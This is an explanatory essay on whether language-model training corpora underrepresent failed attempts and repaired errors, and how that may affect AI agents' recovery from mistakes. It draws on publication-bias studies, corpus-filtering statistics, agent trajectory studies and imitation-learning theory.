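# Failed attempts in language-model training data and the persistence of AI agents

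## The claim and the terms it needs

A large language model learns to write by predicting existing text. Much of that text shows finished work, such as a proof without the approaches the mathematician gave up, or a program without the versions that crashed. The training data may therefore contain few examples of somebody failing, working out why, and continuing. This matters most for AI agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps, because some commands fail in any long task and the agent has to respond. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, an early statement of this concern, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote that language models are "rarely shown fruitful mistakes while training" and that most of their data reflects the outcome of a decision but leaves out the process.

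The claim has three steps. First, training corpora, the text developers train models on, contain few failed attempts. Second, models trained on them therefore recover poorly from errors. Third, agents built on those models therefore handle failure badly, by persisting with the wrong thing, not going back to a point where the work was still sound, or handing problems to a person too soon or too late.

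Each link in the claim can be true or false independently of the others. Even if corpora are as one-sided as claimed, models could still recover well if a few examples are enough or if a later stage of training supplies the practice. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that models inherit the scientific literature's bias towards positive results. Lee also concedes that written accounts of failure may not help a model in the way that years of failed experiments help a senior scientist, and proposes experiments to test this but has not run them. Models could also recover poorly for reasons unrelated to missing text. And a weakness in the model might never show in an agent if the software around the model catches the error first.

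Even if training corpora contain few failed attempts and agents recover worse as a result, it is unclear how the agents would go wrong. Much writing ends with a report of failure, as in an unanswered bug report, and a model that has learned this pattern might give up at the first error. In polished writing each step leads to the next, so a model might continue as if the failed step had worked, or repeat the same command because no other continuation seems more likely. Since a shortage of failed attempts in the data is compatible with both early quitting and endless retrying, finding either in an agent is weak support for the claim unless someone also shows that changing the data changes the behaviour.

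### Stages of training

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens the quantity to increase, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets it out, is

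Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the result as an approximation of the distribution of the training text. The formula has no term for correctness, so a wrong line in a proof counts towards the sum in the same way as a right one. The model learns which text tends to follow which. For example, if diagnosis usually follows an error message in the corpus, the model learns to continue an error message with diagnosis.

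Mid-training continues the same exercise on a smaller, chosen mix of data. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same sum but counts only the tokens of a response, given the prompt, so that the model learns to imitate selected answers or agent runs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks instead of imitating examples, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The errors in RL are on-policy, meaning the model made them itself, whereas people, programs or other models made most of the errors in the other stages' texts.

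*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports the amounts of training data for a family of open models built at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion. It then went through RL in five domains, followed by supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens. RL more often comes last. The proportions also vary between models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of mid-training and 37.5 billion for everything after for SmolLM3, a small open model.

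At this scale, "few" could mean a small share of the text or a small total quantity, and the claim as people usually put it does not specify which matters. If accounts of failure and repair made up only one token in a thousand of the K2 pretraining text, they would still total 15 billion tokens. That is nearly five times the 3.1 billion tokens of real agent runs that *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of mid-training for software agents, assembled.

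### What an agent does, and what it can do after a failure

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent harness is the program that turns that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model then either requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, or writes a message to the user. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message. Control then returns to the user, whether the message reports success, reports failure or asks a question.

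After every result, the model therefore chooses whether to retry or quit by either making another tool call or writing a message. The harness affects this choice too, because it determines how an error appears in the text and may cap the number of turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an agent as the harness and model working together, and either can cause a fault in persistence.

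A trajectory is the full record of a run. *daVinci-Dev* writes it as a task, the state of the code at the start, a sequence of pairs (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T), and a final mark y. Each a is an action, each o is what the environment returned, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A run that hit six errors and overcame them all gets the same mark as one that went smoothly, so recovery is visible only in the pairs.

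After a failed action an agent has five broad options:

- **Repeating** is issuing the same action again.
- **Repairing** is keeping the approach and changing what was wrong with it.
- **Backtracking** is abandoning the approach, returning to an earlier point and trying another.
- **Stopping** is ending the run.
- **Escalating** is handing the problem to a person, by asking for help or by reporting that the task cannot be done.

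Whether repeating, repairing or backtracking is a mistake depends on what went wrong. Repeating is the right response to a server that was briefly busy, and backtracking wastes effort when the only problem is a misspelt file name. All three are forms of persistence, so the length of a run is a poor guide to how well the agent handled the failure.

The K2 Team tracked one bad form of persistence through the stages of training. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a live computer terminal, they counted "interrupt loops", in which an agent spends five or more turns in a row trying to kill or exit whatever is running. These loops occurred in 12.9% of runs after mid-training, 11.6% after RL, and under 1% once supervised fine-tuning had begun. RL changed only the form of the loops. The share of turns within them that exactly copied the previous turn's commands fell from 61.8% to 0.3%, but the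 agent kept trying to interrupt with differently worded commands.

The team attributes the drop in excessive retrying to the behavior demonstrated in the training data. In the fine-tuning runs recorded in this type of terminal, the agent simply waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed unchanged output. The terminal-style data from the last stage of mid-training had 446 such turns, and the agent waited in none of them. The model retried too much when the data lacked these examples of waiting, and the problem almost disappeared after fine-tuning added them. But the data was missing only one response to one situation, which is much narrower than a general shortage of failed attempts. Fine-tuning also introduced new teacher models and the exact response format of the test, so comparing checkpoints cannot show how much the waiting examples contributed on their own.

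### Four kinds of failure in text

Text can contain failure in ways that would teach a model quite different things.

An *unmarked error* is a false statement or a broken piece of code that nothing in the text identifies as wrong. A model in pretraining learns to predict it like any other text.

A *failure with no sequel* is a report that something went wrong, after which the text ends. Examples include an unanswered bug report and a line in a results table showing that a method did not work. A model can learn from these what failure looks like, and perhaps also that work stops after a failure.

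A *repaired failure* includes the diagnosis and the fix, and ideally a check that the fix worked. It is the only one of the four kinds that shows recovery from beginning to end.

An *abandoned attempt* is an approach that its author drops, whether for another approach or for good. A record of one can demonstrate backtracking if it includes the reasons, but otherwise shows only that people sometimes change direction. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) call the loss of such material from research papers the "Storytelling Tax" and propose a format for research records in which every dead end has an entry with the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. They gave agents these entries to consult on five open-ended research tasks. The entries sped up progress but could also keep a capable agent from going beyond what earlier runs had tried. The experiment tested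 what agents read during a task, not what they trained on, but it is a reason not to assume that adding more failures to the record can only help.

Lee instead sorts failures by cause: a flawed method, a sound experiment with a negative result, or a case where nobody can tell which. Failures with the same cause can lead to different outcomes, since a sound negative result may end a paper or start the next experiment. For the claim about recovery, what happens after a failure matters more than its cause, because a corpus full of unmarked errors would contain many failures but no recovery.

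Repaired failures are fairly common in actual work. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In 144 runs, the players made 1,002 failed attempts, about seven per run, and recovered from 916 of them.

### One debugging session and what remains of it

An invented example shows where such material goes. A programmer maintains the sales reports for a shop in New York, and the March report leaves out fourteen orders.

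1. She writes a test that looks for the fourteen orders. It fails, as it should.
2. She suspects the comparison with the end date and changes "before" to "before or at". The test still fails.
3. She runs the same test again, in case the program had reused an old result. Nothing changes.
4. She prints the times of the missing orders. All of them came in after 8 p.m. on 31 March. The database stores times in UTC, four hours ahead, where it was already April.
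5. She converts every stored time to New York time inside the database query. The test passes, but the report now takes forty seconds instead of one.
6. She tries to add an index, a lookup table that speeds up searches, on the converted times. Building it exceeds the server's time limit.
7. She asks on a programming forum why the query is slow. Somebody replies that converting the stored times prevents the database from using the index it already has.
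8. She undoes the changes from steps 2, 5 and 6 and returns to the original query.
9. She converts the start and end of the month to UTC once, before the query runs. The test passes and the report takes a second. She saves the change.

The session contains a repeat (step 3), several attempted repairs, an escalation (step 7) and a backtrack (step 8). It produces three public texts: the final commit, the pull request and the forum thread. The commit is the saved change to the code, with a one-line message. The pull request is the proposal to merge that change into the shared project, with a description for reviewers.

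| Step | Final commit | Pull request | Forum thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for the fault | The test | The test and a description of the fault | Nothing |
| 2. Wrong guess | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. Same test again | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4. Cause found | Nothing | One sentence | Nothing |
| 5. Slow fix | Nothing | Nothing | The code and the timing |
| 6. Index fails | Nothing | Nothing | A passing mention |
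| 7. Question and reply | Nothing | Nothing | Both |
| 8. Return to the original query | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 9. Working fix | The new code | The new code and a summary | Nothing |

The commit is a clean solution. The pull request is in a sense a repaired failure, since it contains a fault, a cause and a fix, but the fault is the one she set out to remove. It omits her own mistakes along the way, so a reader would assume she went straight from symptom to cause. The forum thread shows the most failure and includes a diagnosis, but it ends before the repair unless she returns to report it. None of the three includes the wrong guess, the pointless rerun or the backtrack.

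Real projects can leave more than this, since some programmers save their work at every step and a pull request may include the logs of failed automatic tests. But Negara, Vakilian and colleagues (2012), in *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code Evolution?*, found version control histories incomplete, imprecise, and useless for relating code changes to the test runs around them. Prose accounts can also leave out the steps. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) screened ninety accounts of people building software with AI help, and fifty-five of them mentioned revision but summarised it without giving the sequence.

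Model developers then filter what is left. The K2 Team and *daVinci-Dev* both build training data from pull requests and keep only those that a project merged, excluding those that reviewers rejected or authors abandoned. Both also try to reconstruct the development process. The K2 Team has a language model read the discussion, the earlier files and the successive changes, then write the reasoning the developer might have had before each change. For the New York session, this would produce a plausible train of thought leading to step 9, but it could not recover step 2 or step 8 because nothing the model reads records them.

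If an agent had done the same work, its trajectory would contain all nine steps, because the harness appends every command and result to it. Liu and colleagues observe that research done with AI assistants now produces such records as a by-product, but that there is no established practice for keeping them.

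## How much failure is recorded in published text and in training corpora

The programmer in New York made several mistakes, and none of them appear in her commit. Mistakes like these can be missing from a training corpus because people never wrote them down or published them, or because the developers who assembled the corpus discarded the pages that included them. Researchers have measured the first kind of loss carefully for scientific results but only roughly for software. They have studied the second kind much less.

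### Results that scientists do not publish

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to favour results that support a hypothesis. *Negative Results Are Disappearing from Most Disciplines and Countries* (Fanelli, 2012) examined more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 that reported testing a hypothesis. The share reporting support for the hypothesis rose from about 70% to about 86%. A survey of published papers cannot rule out that the share rose because scientists became better at choosing hypotheses.

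*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) avoided this problem by starting from studies instead of papers. It followed 221 survey experiments that a US research programme had approved and run for social scientists, so it covered unpublished studies as well as published ones. Researchers never wrote up about 65% of the experiments with null results, compared with about 4% of those with strong results. Most of the missing null results therefore never reached an editor.

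Another way to estimate the loss is to look at registered reports, which journals accept on the strength of the study's plan, before anyone knows the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Many of the registered reports were replications, which may explain part of the gap.

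These studies show that many failures go unpublished, but mainly failures that were not followed by a fix. A null result usually comes from an experiment that went to plan but tested a wrong idea. Training a model on all the unpublished null results would give it more information about which hypotheses are false, but few examples of people making a mistake and fixing it. Both positive and negative papers leave out those episodes, because a methods section describes the procedure that worked in the end. The publication-bias figures don't measure how many such episodes there were.

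Mathematics has no null results in this sense, but its papers leave out even more of the process, since a proof needs only the steps that hold. Few mathematicians work in a way that records their failed attempts publicly, but some projects have done so. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help find a new proof of a known theorem in the comments of a blog. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (Gowers and Nielsen, 2009) reports about 800 substantive comments from 27 people over 37 days, totaling about 170,000 words. The comments, which anyone could read on the open web, include ideas that the group tried and dropped.

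### What failed reactions are worth to a model

Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016), in *Machine-Learning-Assisted Materials Discovery Using Failed Experiments*, copied thousands of reactions from old laboratory notebooks, including many failed, unpublished ones. They used these reactions to train a classifier to predict from the ingredients and conditions whether crystals would form. When they tried its recommendations on new ingredients, 89% of the reactions succeeded, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. The comparison was with human judgement, so it does not show how much the failed reactions contributed.

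Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*, came closer to isolating it. They imitated the biases of the published literature in reaction data, for instance by removing reactions with low yields. Models trained on the remaining data made worse predictions, because data on successful reactions alone doesn't show which reactions fail.

*Negative Chemical Data Boosts Language Models in Reaction Outcome Prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025) later extended this to language models, using reinforcement learning to train a model that writes out the product of a reaction. The model reached state-of-the-art accuracy with as few as 20 successful reactions and at least 40 times as many unsuccessful ones. Reinforcement learning can use the unsuccessful reactions because it can lower the probability of an output, whereas next-token training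 has no direct way to use an example of what not to predict.

These results are good evidence that the missing failures contain useful information, but much weaker evidence about recovery from failure. In each case, a failed reaction was a labelled data point, such as "these conditions, no product", and the model had to predict the label of the next one. None of the models had to run an experiment, see it fail and decide what to do next.

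### Failures in software records

Software projects publish far more of their working records than laboratories do, but their tools also remove failed attempts from those records. If the programmer in New York had saved her work in a commit after each of her nine steps, her branch (her separate copy of the code) would contain commits for the slow query and the index that failed to build. Many projects "squash" a branch when they merge it, replacing all its commits with one that contains only the net change. Anything she added and later removed would disappear, so the squashed commit would contain the same changes as the one she actually made.

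Issue trackers record more failures. In an issue, somebody reports a fault, often with the error message, and others suggest causes and ask for tests. Developers of code models have used this material for years. The training data for *StarCoder*, an open code model by Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), contained 54 gigabytes of GitHub issues and 32 gigabytes of commits alongside 783 gigabytes of code. However, the repair is usually in a separate pull request. Unless the developers of the corpus join the two, the failure and its repair appear in the training data as separate documents.

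Computational notebooks, which mix code with its output, can also preserve errors if the author leaves them in. In *A Large-Scale Study About Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019) re-ran hundreds of thousands of public notebooks. Only about 24% ran to the end without an error, and about 4% gave the same results as before. Many of the errors came from missing libraries or files, or from names the code had not yet defined. Most of these failures are unmarked errors, because the saved page shows the output from the author's own machine.

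### Forums, and what filters do to them

The web is full of people asking for help, which is the most obvious evidence against the idea that failure is rarely recorded. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a typical corpus comes from pages where people ask for help. They started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open corpora. They cleaned the text with rules and removed duplicates, which left 200 billion tokens. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the labels of a much larger language model, and used it to sort every page into one of 24 formats.

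Comment sections and discussion forums, which the team merged because the models could not reliably tell them apart, made up 8.3% of the tokens. Question-and-answer forums and customer support pages, such as troubleshooting guides, added 0.8% each. Together, these formats made up nearly a tenth of the corpus, or about 20 billion tokens. Each page received only one label, so a blog post with a long argument in its comments could count as a blog. But much of what people write in comment sections has nothing to do with solving a problem, and the format labels don't identify the threads that do.

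Developers usually filter such a corpus again for quality. Wettig and colleagues examined two common filters. FineWeb-Edu uses a small model that imitates a larger model's ratings of educational value. DCLM-fasttext looks for pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Each filter selected the 29 billion highest-scoring tokens of the 200 billion. Multiplying the published shares by these totals gives the approximate amount of each format that survived:

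| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 16.6 billion tokens | 1.3 billion (8% kept) | 3.6 billion (22% kept) |
| Question-and-answer forums | 1.6 billion | 0.35 billion (22% kept) | 0.75 billion (47% kept) |
| Customer support | 1.6 billion | 0.17 billion (11% kept) | 0.09 billion (5% kept) |
| Academic writing | 5.4 billion | 2.8 billion (52% kept) | 1.4 billion (26% kept) |
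| All formats | 200 billion | 29 billion (15% kept) | 29 billion (15% kept) |

Filtering does not reduce every kind of text that records failure. Both filters raised the share of question-and-answer forums, and DCLM-fasttext more than tripled it. But FineWeb-Edu shifted the corpus strongly from discussion toward finished exposition. The corpus went from about three tokens of comments and discussion per token of academic writing to less than half a token. DCLM-fasttext left that ratio nearly unchanged, so two corpora made from the same web pages can differ severalfold in how much discussion they contain.

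Developers choose between filters by training small models and comparing their scores on benchmarks. Wettig and colleagues used nine benchmarks, all of which test knowledge or common sense with short questions. A filter that removed every debugging thread could do well on these benchmarks, because none of them requires a model to detect a mistake and continue.

Rule-based cleaning can remove records of failure before any quality filter runs. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) introduced C4, an early and widely used corpus. Its rules kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and dropped any page containing a curly bracket. The first rule removes most lines of an error log, and the second would usually remove a forum thread that quotes JavaScript or C code. Newer rules are more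 lenient, but many still remove pages with a lot of repetition, which could include a log in which the same command fails five times in a row.

Deduplication can also remove part of the record of a failure. Removing whole pages that nearly match does little harm, because one copy of the thread remains. But some pipelines also delete individual paragraphs that duplicate text elsewhere. A common error message appears in thousands of threads, so this could delete the message and leave the replies, and the model would then be trained on a diagnosis without the error it explains. It is unclear how often this happens, because the published statistics describe formats and not the contents of threads.

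### Public logs of coding agents

AI agents produce a new kind of record that could fill some of these gaps, since a trajectory contains every failed command. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, collected the sessions behind 7,581 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent wrote for 1,602 public projects. The median pull request took 44 iterations, each consisting of a piece of reasoning followed by actions and their results. Developers intervened with instructions in 42% of cases, and 31% of the pull requests were never merged.

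Some of these records show failure and recovery from beginning to end. In one of the twenty cases that the team read closely, a developer asked the agent to change a timeout in a particular configuration file, but it edited a script instead. The developer had the agent undo everything, then pointed it to the right file. The agent made the change and the developer merged it. In another case, the developer tried nine times to explain a misunderstanding, then gave up and closed the pull request. The developer then assigned the same task to the agent again, and the second attempt succeeded after six more rounds of comments.

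Across the twenty cases, the developers intervened 36 times by the team's count. Six times they asked the agent to fix a failure it had caused or should have noticed, and another six times they pointed out that it had misunderstood the task or left it unfinished. In these twelve interventions a person identified the problem, so the sessions contain more evidence of how agents respond to correction than of how they find their own mistakes.

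The K2 Team and *daVinci-Dev* both follow the usual practice of keeping only merged pull requests. Applied to this material, that filter would discard 2,356 of the 7,581 runs but keep 78% of those in which a developer corrected the agent. It would mostly remove abandoned attempts. The unmerged runs also tended to have a longer first stretch of work, with a median of 39 iterations against 34 for merged runs.

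So far, little of this text is likely to reach a corpus by accident. Sohail and colleagues chose Copilot because most other coding agents leave no public logs. Even for Copilot, they had to open each session page in an automated browser and save what appeared on the screen. A crawler that downloads pages without running their scripts would probably miss the contents. Agent companies have their own users' logs and can train on them where their terms allow, so the supply may be growing much faster inside companies than in public.

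Stack Overflow, the largest forum for programmers, is one of the older sources of recorded failure, and it is shrinking. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Programmers who once would have posted a failing query now often paste it into a private chat, which leaves no public record.

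### Direct counts in mathematical text

Page formats and merge rates are indirect evidence. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for the behaviour itself. They drew 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two large collections of mathematical web pages. A language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then read each document and counted four behaviours:

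- **Backtracking** is an explicit change of approach after an error, as in "This approach won't work because...".
- **Verification** is checking an intermediate result.
- **Subgoal setting** is breaking a problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining** is working back from the desired answer.

Only the first two have much to do with failure. The team also defines backtracking broadly, as any explicit revision rather than only a return to an earlier point. They plotted the average count per document and concluded that backtracking and verification "appear infrequently", even in text selected for its mathematics. This is the most direct evidence available for the first link in the claim.

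Gandhi and colleagues still found enough examples with the same classifier to build a training set of 8.3 million tokens. They used it to pick out documents with the four behaviours, then had a model rewrite them in a uniform format.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) searched OpenWebMath for passages from which models might have learned to recheck their work. They asked GPT-4o for phrases typical of an "aha moment", received 31, and looked for similar passages using MinHash, a technique that estimates how much two texts overlap. They report "a significant number" of matches in discussion forums, but no total.

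The four printed threads differ considerably in how much failure they contain. In one, a statistician gives advice and ends with "Does that make sense?", and nobody has made a mistake. In another, a student describes how they picture a cylinder and asks whether it is correct, and the helper confirms that it is. In a third, about a puzzle, other users correct a reader who has misunderstood the rules. Only the thread on coin flips has a clear error in the working, a diagnosis and an acknowledgement. One user posts a calculation, another replies that the approach is good but the probabilities of heads and tails are swapped, and the first user acknowledges the error.

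In both threads that contain a correction, it comes from someone other than the person who made the mistake. This is typical of forums, where people post when they cannot find the problem themselves. A model trained on such text could become good at correcting someone else's mistake in the next message but have few examples of writers catching their own errors mid-solution.

Yeo and colleagues also used a search engine to find pages that demonstrate checking. One, from a maths education site, describes a student who solves *x* + 7 = 10 in a hurry and writes *x* = 2. She puts her answer back into the equation, gets 9 and realises that she has to find a different solution. She catches her own error, but a teacher invented her as an illustration, and the example ends before she finds the right answer.

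The team suggests that long reasoning with self-correction may have originated in human dialogue. The main reason for caution, which they also mention, is that discussion forums are a common source in OpenWebMath. Matches in forums would therefore be frequent even if forums had no more of these phrases per page than other sources. The phrases are also a loose test, since nine of the 31 only announce step-by-step work (for example, "Let's think step by step") and several others are ordinary requests for confirmation.

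### How far to trust the measures

A language model used to count documents with backtracking can give a badly wrong count, especially when backtracking is rare. Suppose that 1% of 200,000 documents contain backtracking, and that a classifier finds 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 1,800 documents correctly and 3,960 wrongly. The apparent rate would be almost 3%, and about two thirds of the flagged documents would contain no backtracking.

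*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger error in measuring revisions in the output of reasoning models. The study compared the labels of two language-model judges with those of people who labeled 60 sentences without knowing which version of a model had written them. For the model before reinforcement learning, the human labels implied that 1.3% of sentences were revisions, while one judge's figure was 26.0% and the other's was 1.5%. The sample is small and comes from models, not web pages, but it shows that two reasonable judges can differ by a factor of seventeen on the same text.

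False alarms of this kind mostly strengthen the conclusion from Gandhi and colleagues' count, because they would make backtracking look more common than it is. Missed cases are a greater concern, because a classifier that looks for explicit statements could overlook an author who starts again with a different substitution without saying so.

Searching for marker words such as "wait" avoids the need for judges but has its own problems. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) uses a list of seventeen terms to detect self-reflection in the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The word "wait" alone accounted for about 97.2% of the instances. In a web corpus, where "wait" usually has its ordinary meaning, the same search would return mostly irrelevant matches. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a longer list that includes "actually", "instead"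 and "rather than". The paper describes this as a surface measure not yet checked against human labels, and uses it only to compare experimental conditions.

Marker lists also miss backtracking that models and people express in other words. Kou and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens but opened sentences with "but" 98.3 times. In software, backtracking may involve no words at all. When the programmer in New York undid three changes and returned to her original query, a complete log would have included a command that restored the old file, which a search for "wait" or "on second thought" would miss.

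Finally, both direct counts cover only mathematics. Web pages about mathematics are mostly textbook explanations, worked solutions and homework questions, and there is no reason to assume that pages about software, medicine or car repair have the same proportions. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of diagnosed and repaired failures across a whole pretraining corpus.

### What models write after pretraining

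Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its training text, so the output of a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, is a rough guide to what the corpus contained. Kou and colleagues gave math problems to versions from successive training stages of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and counted how often each wrote "wait". The rate rose from about 0.04 per 1,000 tokens after pretraining to 4.03 after mid-training on a mix that included other models' reasoning.

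The low first figure is consistent with ordinary web text containing few worked solutions in which the writer stops and reconsiders. However, OLMo-3 solved only about 0.1% of the problems at that stage, so its output may be poor evidence of how it would continue a serious attempt. The comparison also links the word only to a stage of training, not to particular documents.

Model developers now add large amounts of machine-written reasoning during mid-training, before fine-tuning begins, and in some cases during pretraining itself. The base models of MiMo-7B and SmolLM3, whose pretraining mixes included reasoning data, produced "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens. The older Qwen2.5-32B did not produce it once in 424,454 tokens. The claim that training data omits the process of reaching a result, which was accurate for models of 2024, may no longer hold for some newer ones, at least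 in mathematics.

Long reasoning traces contain many alternative approaches, but *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) points out that models often explore another approach after they have already reached the correct answer. Such passages demonstrate checking and persistence, but not recovery from failure.

Models can also learn some self-correction from pretraining on mostly web text. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested partly trained OLMo-2 models, whose data came largely from ordinary web pages, by giving them reasoning with planted errors. The models showed at least some ability to correct the error in about 64.2% of task attempts, although they seldom stated that anything was wrong. Explicit reflection became more common with more pretraining. The researchers write that this much reflection surprised them, given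 the data. They leave open which kinds of documents produced it, but the corpus must contain enough of them for a model to learn from.

### A small share of a very large corpus

The size of the corpora makes that plausible. *OpenWebMath* (Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues, 2023) contains 6.3 million documents with 14.7 billion tokens. If only one document in a hundred included a real change of approach, there would still be 63,000 of them, with almost 150 million tokens, about eighteen times as many as in the training set Gandhi and colleagues built.

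The same reasoning applies to general web text. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, comments, forums and support pages made up 9.9% of the tokens. A pretraining corpus of 15.1 trillion tokens, the size the K2 Team used, would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens of such pages if it had the same composition. The amount of text in which somebody diagnoses a problem and fixes it depends on an unknown fraction of that:

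| Assumed fraction of these pages | Tokens of repaired failure | Share of the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 30 billion | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 150 million | 0.001% |

Real corpora differ from this one because developers add code, books and synthetic text and apply stronger filters. FineWeb-Edu, for example, halved the share of comments and discussion. The fractions in the table are guesses, chosen to cover a wide range. Even the lowest gives more text than a person could read in two years at eight hours a day, so the claim cannot assume that models have never seen a repaired failure.

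The claim is stronger when it is limited to long attempts. The average OpenWebMath document has about 2,300 tokens, which is enough for a question, a wrong calculation and a correction, but not for a day of debugging. The median Copilot pull request took 44 iterations, and a failure late in such a run may have been caused thirty steps earlier. Forum posters normally reduce a problem to the smallest example that still fails before asking for help, which removes the steps between cause and symptom. A corpus could therefore contain billions of tokens of short corrections but very little text in which somebody traces a fault back through hours of their own work. Neither of the direct counts measured how far apart an error and its correction were.

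## Why a model trained on clean solutions can miss its own errors

A model trained on a corpus with no failed attempts would still make mistakes, because no model copies its training text perfectly. After a mistake, it would have to continue from text unlike any in the corpus. Robotics researchers studied this problem, which they call distribution shift, well before large language models existed.

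### How one mistake leads to more

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's choices. For example, developers might record a skilled driver and train a program to predict the steering from the view ahead. A skilled driver rarely leaves the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of steering back from the edge of the road. If a small error takes the program there, it has almost nothing to copy, and its next choice may take it further off course.

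Supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation learning, in which a model learns to do what experts did in similar situations. Pretraining is in effect imitation learning too, with writers as the experts and the text so far as the situation. A model that has seen only correct proofs has no examples of how to continue after it writes a wrong line, just as a driving program trained only on good driving has no examples of how to recover after it drifts out of its lane.

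Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. The theorem, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

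J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The chance of leaving the expert's path during the run is at most Tε. In the worst case, every step of such a run has the maximum loss of 1, for a total of T, and multiplying this total by Tε gives T²ε.

With an error rate of 2% and 50 steps, T²ε is 50. This is no help as a limit, since 50 steps can't cost more than 50 anyway. But Ross and colleagues also cite a case in which the damage can be calculated exactly. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, and then has to work from its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

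T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

which comes to about 14.6 for the same numbers. One can picture a program that tracks whether a light is on or off by noting each flick of the switch. A single missed flick makes every later entry wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel the first. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number would be 1.

The cost grows only in proportion to T if the learner's error rate is low in the situations it gets itself into and the expert can recover from those situations at a limited extra cost. Ross and colleagues proposed a training method for this, called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and these answers are added to the training data for the next round.

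The theorem gives reason for concern about language models, but it doesn't predict how they will behave. It describes the worst case for a learner that has seen only the expert's path, whereas real corpora contain at least some corrections. A model may also generalise from corrections of other people's errors to its own. And an agent that runs a bad command often gets an error message, a situation that programming forums cover at length.

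### What repair is worth over fifty steps

If an agent makes an error at 2% of steps, independently each time, a run of 50 steps is free of errors with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Suppose that the agent repairs 80% of its errors at once. Then only 0.4% of steps leave lasting damage, and 0.996⁵⁰, or about 82%, of runs end well. The value of repair increases with the length of the task:

| Share of errors repaired at once | Runs of 50 steps that end well | Runs of 200 steps that end well |
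|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 2% |
| 50% | 61% | 13% |
| 80% | 82% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% | 82% |

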